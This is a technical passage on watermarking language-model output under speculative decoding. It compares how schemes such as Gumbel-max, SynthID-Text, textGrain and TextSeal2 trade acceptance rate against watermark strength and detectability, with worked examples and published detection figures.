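A more cautious design can make the watermark even harder to detect in edited text. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) derive the share of watermarked tokens below which no test can detect the watermark. This limit depends on the text's length and on how uncertain the model typically is. If the model's most likely token typically has a probability of about 0.9 and the text has 10,000 tokens, their formulas put the limit at around 3% for the Gumbel-max watermark and 10% for the basic form of textGrain. The formulas describe how the limits scale with text length and omit constant factors, so the comparison is more informative than the individual percentages. They attribute the gap to how OpenAI built textGrain, and construct a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness but remains detectable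 where textGrain does not.

Hu and Huang's 7% figure and OpenAI's detection rates measure different things on different models and watermarks, but an operator has to weigh them together. More hardware can make up for a few percent of lost speed, but nothing can restore a signal that the sampler never put into the text, and editing removes a large part of any signal that is there. On the 2024 figures, the method that keeps the speed saves a few percent of the running cost but gives up most of the signal, which is already scarcer than speed. The method makes the most sense for long texts that people rarely edit.

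## Do the schemes of 2026 escape the trade-off?

The schemes of 2026 largely escape the trade-off in practice, but none contradicts the theorem. Sander et al. and He et al. keep the full acceptance rate and recover much of the lost watermark signal by letting the emitted token depend on the draft model, which is incompatible with exact strength. Liu et al. keep exact strength and regain speed by drafting several tokens for each position.

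### What the speed-keeping method wastes

Information strength is the measure that He and colleagues put in place of Hu and Huang's yes-or-no criterion: the entropy of P minus the average entropy that remains once the code is known. An equivalent formula is

𝔼[Σ R_E(P)(i) log(R_E(P)(i) / P(i))],

averaged over codes. The logarithm compares how likely a token is with the watermark and without it, so information strength is the evidence that an average token gives to the best possible test. It reaches its maximum only if the code leaves nothing to chance.

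By this measure, Hu and Huang's speed-keeping method weakens the watermark. With P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) again, and the Gumbel-max watermark, the sampler keeps the draft model's token whenever it is A or B, so the code determines the output. When the draft model proposes C, which happens 40% of the time, a fresh coin toss determines whether the sampler keeps C or replaces it with A. Even someone with the key cannot predict that toss, so each such position loses one bit. The information strength falls to 1.49 − 0.4 = 1.09 bits, and the best test needs 37% more text to detect the watermark.

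He and colleagues use a pair of ten-token distributions in which the draft model assigns one token a probability of 0.4 and the target model assigns it 0.1. Their formulas give these values for that pair and the Gumbel-max watermark.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Share of maximum information strength |
|---|---|---|
| Strength-keeping | 0.63 | 100% |
| Speed-keeping | 0.70 | 67% |
| Speed-keeping, with replacements watermarked under a second code | 0.70 | 90% |
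| Pseudorandom acceptance | 0.70 | 100% |

The third row is SynthID's fast recipe applied to the Gumbel-max watermark. Mixing a method that preserves speed with the one that preserves strength, in varying proportions, gives a trade-off curve that shows how much strength is available at each acceptance rate. SynthID's curve lies above Hu and Huang's, but neither reaches the point where strength and acceptance are both at their maximum, as the scheme in the last row does.

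### Putting the coin into the code

What remains random in SynthID's recipe is the coin that accepts or rejects a draft. He and colleagues generate that coin from the key as well. Their code has three independent parts:

- The draft part selects the drafted token i from Q.
- The acceptance part supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler keeps the draft if u < P(i)/Q(i).
- The target part selects the replacement token after a rejection, or the bonus token if the sampler has kept every draft.

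To anyone without the key, u looks like an ordinary random number. It is independent of the draft, so the acceptance rate is still 1 − TV(P, Q) and the output distribution still averages to P. But the key now determines every choice. By their Theorem 4.1, if the underlying watermark fixes the token once the code is known, the accelerated scheme is unbiased, keeps the full acceptance rate and has information strength equal to the entropy of P. The Gumbel-max watermark meets this condition exactly, and SynthID comes close with 30 tournament rounds.

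He and colleagues tested the scheme with two pairs of models on ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations. With four drafted tokens per round, Llama-7B with a 68-million-parameter draft model produced 2.10 tokens per run of the target model, and Gemma-7B with Gemma-2B as the draft model produced 3.29. Unwatermarked speculative sampling gave the same figures for both pairs.

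The Gumbel-max version rejected no more drafts than unwatermarked speculative sampling, but it took 8% to 15% longer per token. For the Llama pair, SynthID took 42 milliseconds per token with four drafts and 45 without any, while unwatermarked speculative sampling took 16. Most of SynthID's time in this implementation clearly goes into computing the tournament, and a better acceptance rule cannot reduce that time.

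At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new detectors also found more watermarked answers of a given length than detectors that ignore u. They found fewer than an ideal detector that always correctly identifies which part of the code produced each token, though the gap was small by 200 tokens.

That gap exists because the best test in the theory uses P and Q, while a real detector has only the text and the key. It can compute two scores for every token, one from the draft part of the code and one from the target part, but only one of them contains the signal. The number u helps identify which one. In the three-token example, an A with u = 0.3 must be a kept draft, since the sampler rejects C only when u is at least 0.5. With u = 0.7, the odds are 3 to 4 that the A was a draft rather than a replacement. A real detector cannot compute the cutoff, because it changes with P and Q at every position.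 He and colleagues therefore fit a single threshold on sample texts for the Gumbel-max watermark and train a small neural network for SynthID.

Even the ideal detector in this comparison is given only which score to read, not the model's probabilities, so it too detects less than information strength allows. An outside test by Liu and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Pseudorandom acceptance made the watermark easier to detect than Hu and Huang's speed-keeping method did, but harder to detect than the methods that keep exact strength. Maximum information strength describes what the best possible test could detect, and an operator who uses a simple test may not get the benefit.

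### Why the theorem still stands

The scheme meets Hu and Huang's condition on speed, so by their theorem it must fail their condition on strength. For example, suppose the code has draft part U = (0.5, 0.7, 0.7) and u = 0.7. The draft model proposes C, the sampler rejects it because 0.7 exceeds 0.5, and the output is A. If the draft model instead agrees perfectly with the target, so that Q = P, it proposes B under the same code, and the sampler keeps it. The output changes even though the target model and the code stay the same, so no function R_E(P) can describe both cases, because it does not depend on Q.

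The scheme also passes the sign test from Sander and colleagues' acceptance bound, which requires that no token's emitted probability be above its drafted probability under some codes and below it under others. The emitted and drafted probabilities differ only because of rejections. The sampler rejects a token only if it is less likely under P than under Q, and always replaces it with a token that is more likely under P. So for every pair P and Q, a token with P(i) < Q(i) can only lose probability, a token with P(i) > Q(i) can only gain it, and a token with P(i) = Q(i) keeps its drafted probability.

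Hu and Huang's proof does not apply to such a scheme, because the proof requires the emitted distribution not to depend on Q. He et al. write that they break the trade-off, which is accurate for the quantity they define. But the operator does lose something, because maximum information strength preserves the performance of only the best detector, while exact strength preserves that of every possible detector.

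### Replacing a rejected token under the same code

If drafts and replacements shared one code, the detector would not have to guess, but simply using the code twice distorts the text. In an example from Sander and colleagues, Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), P = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the sampler rejects the draft model's proposal of the first token. The replacement should then be the third token 75% of the time, but applying the Gumbel-max rule to the same code again selects it 86% of the time. The draft token already gives information about the code, so the second choice has to account for it.

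Their solution treats the waiting times behind the Gumbel-max rule as a race, in which token i runs a distance E_i = −log(U_i) at a speed equal to its probability. In the draft race, the speeds are Q(i). If the winner finishes at time τ, a losing token j has covered τQ(j) and has E_j − τQ(j) left. In the example above, the second token ran three times as fast as the third and still lost, so its distance was probably longer. A second race over the full distances would put it at a disadvantage for that reason.

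The leftovers do not have this problem because the distances follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. However far a token has run without finishing, its remaining distance has the same distribution as its full distance had at the start. The losers' leftovers are therefore independent of which token won and work as well as new random numbers. The sampler can race them at different speeds and still get the right probabilities. The result still carries the watermark because the leftovers come from the original code.

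TextSeal2 also uses this second race to decide whether to keep the draft. In the running example, suppose the draft model proposes C, which the sampler should keep half the time and otherwise replace with A. A runs its leftover distance at speed 0.5. The tokens at the next position join the race, each at a speed of half its target probability, so their speeds also add up to 0.5. If A finishes first, the sampler discards C and emits A. If a token at the next position finishes first, the sampler keeps C and emits that token after it. With U = (0.5, 0.7, 0.7), A has 0.43 left to run and finishes at time 0.85, so the sampler keeps C only if a token at the next position finishes sooner.

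When a round has several drafted tokens, all their positions take part in the same race, with speeds set by a technique called block verification. This technique evaluates the drafted tokens together, so a likely later token can make up for an unlikely earlier one. On average, it keeps at least as many tokens as the ordinary test.

The detector can then use one score per token without knowing where a round ended. Sander and colleagues found that unwatermarked tokens scored 1 on average, kept draft tokens 1.42, and the last tokens of a round 1.34. When they instead drew the last token under an independent key, it averaged 0.84 when scored with the draft key, so it counted as evidence against the watermark. Those last tokens made up 37% of the text.

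### How much detection survives

Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer ELI5 questions while a 0.8-billion-parameter model drafted eight tokens per round. The table gives the share of 200-token answers detected at a false-positive rate of 0.001.

| Watermark | Detected without drafts | Detected with drafts | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | unchanged |
| AutoMark, with a second key for replacements | 91% | 60% | unchanged |
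| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | unchanged |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | unchanged |
| textGrain, with a second key for replacements | 89% | 67% | unchanged |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own recipe | 89% | 84% | 5% fewer |

AutoMark is the best-controlled comparison for TextSeal2, because the two samplers are statistically identical without drafts. The 29-point difference with drafts therefore comes from how each scheme chooses the last token of a round. TextSeal, Meta's earlier watermark, picks one of two keys at random for each token and uses the other key for replacements. Its detector cannot determine which key was used, so it averages two scores, which weakens the signal even without a draft model.

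OpenAI's recipe for textGrain is a version of Hu and Huang's strength-keeping method, since it checks drafts against the watermarked distributions. Its 5% loss of tokens per round is within the 5% to 8% that Hu and Huang measured in 2024. The detection gap between textGrain under this recipe and TextSeal2 is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to +11 points. With a better test, which gives less weight to tokens the model had little choice about, textGrain under this recipe reached 96% and TextSeal2 95%. TextSeal2's clearer advantage over OpenAI's recipe is therefore speed. Under either test, TextSeal2 still has better detection than the methods that keep the acceptance rate.

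The schemes are compared at equal diversity, meaning that each scheme's answers to the same question under the same key are equally similar to one another. Without this condition, a watermark could always gain signal by making its output less random. TextSeal2 mixes fresh noise into the code, and at a typical setting the key determines a little under two thirds of each token's entropy. The results therefore concern watermarks well below maximum strength. With no fresh noise, the key would fix every token, as it does under pseudorandom acceptance.

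Meta also had to write its own version of textGrain, because OpenAI has not released the code. textGrain matches blocks of the vocabulary to the columns of a table derived from the key, and OpenAI's report omits the table's size. Meta chose 256 blocks and 256 columns. The number of columns may matter, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the detector OpenAI proposed, which adds up token scores, is optimal if that number is fixed but not if it grows. SynthID-Text may also be at a disadvantage, because Meta scored it with a simple statistical test rather than a detector trained on examples.

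Meta did not measure a speed-up either. Its experimental code calls the draft model for one answer at a time and runs three times slower than generation without drafts. The evidence for unchanged speed is the number of tokens per round and the time taken by the second race, which was 0.33 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.38 for ordinary block verification. Computing the codes for drafted positions added 2.4 milliseconds per token, though this work could run alongside the draft model.

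TextSeal2 still has two familiar weaknesses, predictable text and edited text. On competition mathematics problems, where the model has little choice over most tokens, it detected only 41% of answers from their first 2,048 tokens, though this was the best result of any scheme tested. In a separate test without drafts, randomly replacing 20% of the tokens cut its detection rate from 92% to 27%, and paraphrasing by another model cut it to 6%.

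### Several drafts for each position

Liu and colleagues do the opposite and never let the draft model influence the output token. With one draft per position, their scheme amounts to Hu and Huang's strength-keeping method with the Gumbel-max watermark. They report that this version nevertheless "dominates both Pareto endpoints", meaning both of Hu and Huang's methods. Its rule cannot explain a higher acceptance rate, because it never keeps drafts more often than the ordinary test does, so the difference presumably comes from the implementations.

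To produce several drafts, each token runs the race repeatedly, over a new exponentially distributed distance each time. The finishing times form a Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur at random at a constant average rate. At the draft model's speeds, the first B finishes give B independent drafts from Q. The sampler still emits the token that finishes first at the target's speeds, and the round continues if that token is among the drafts.

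Each additional draft gives the target's choice another chance to match. When the target picks A in the running example, a draft misses it with probability 0.4. For B the probability is 1/6, and for C it is zero. The misses multiply, so the acceptance rate with B drafts is

1 − 0.5 × 0.4^B − 0.3 × (1/6)^B,

which gives 0.75 for one draft, 0.91 for two and 0.99 for four. Liu and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, 1 − Σ P(i)(P(i)/(P(i) + Q(i)))^B, which guarantees 0.71 and 0.90 for two and four drafts on this pair.

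The watermarked scheme's 0.91 with two drafts should be compared with unwatermarked speculative sampling that also uses two drafts, rather than with the 0.8 it achieves with one. On this pair, the best unwatermarked rule for two drafts would never reject. Two drafts from Q include at least one A 51% of the time, and the output must be A only 50% of the time. Both drafts are C 16% of the time, and the output must be C 20% of the time. The remaining cases can supply the right number of Bs. The watermark therefore lowers the acceptance rate from 1 to 0.91 and still reduces speed somewhat, as the authors expect when the number of drafts is fixed.

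In their experiments, the watermark caused no obvious slowdown. Watermarked Qwen2.5-7B, summarising news articles with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model, produced 2.80 tokens per step with two drafts and 3.41 with eight. An earlier multi-draft sampler without a watermark, by Rowan, Phan and Khisti, produced 2.80 and 3.38. That sampler also limits how far the output may depend on the drafts, so it may not be the fastest possible. With the watermark, going from two to eight drafts raised the tokens per step by 22% but generation speed by only 16%, because the target model has to check every branch.

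In return, the operator gets output that does not depend on the draft model, which affects only how many tokens each round produces. An operator can replace the draft model with a newer version and, with the same key and prompt, still reproduce earlier text exactly, which helps with testing and debugging. The detector also keeps working as before. When Liu and colleagues changed only the draft model or its settings, the detection rate of their single-draft scheme moved by at most 1 percentage point, compared with 6 to 11 points under pseudorandom acceptance and 12 to 22 under Hu and Huang's speed-keeping method.
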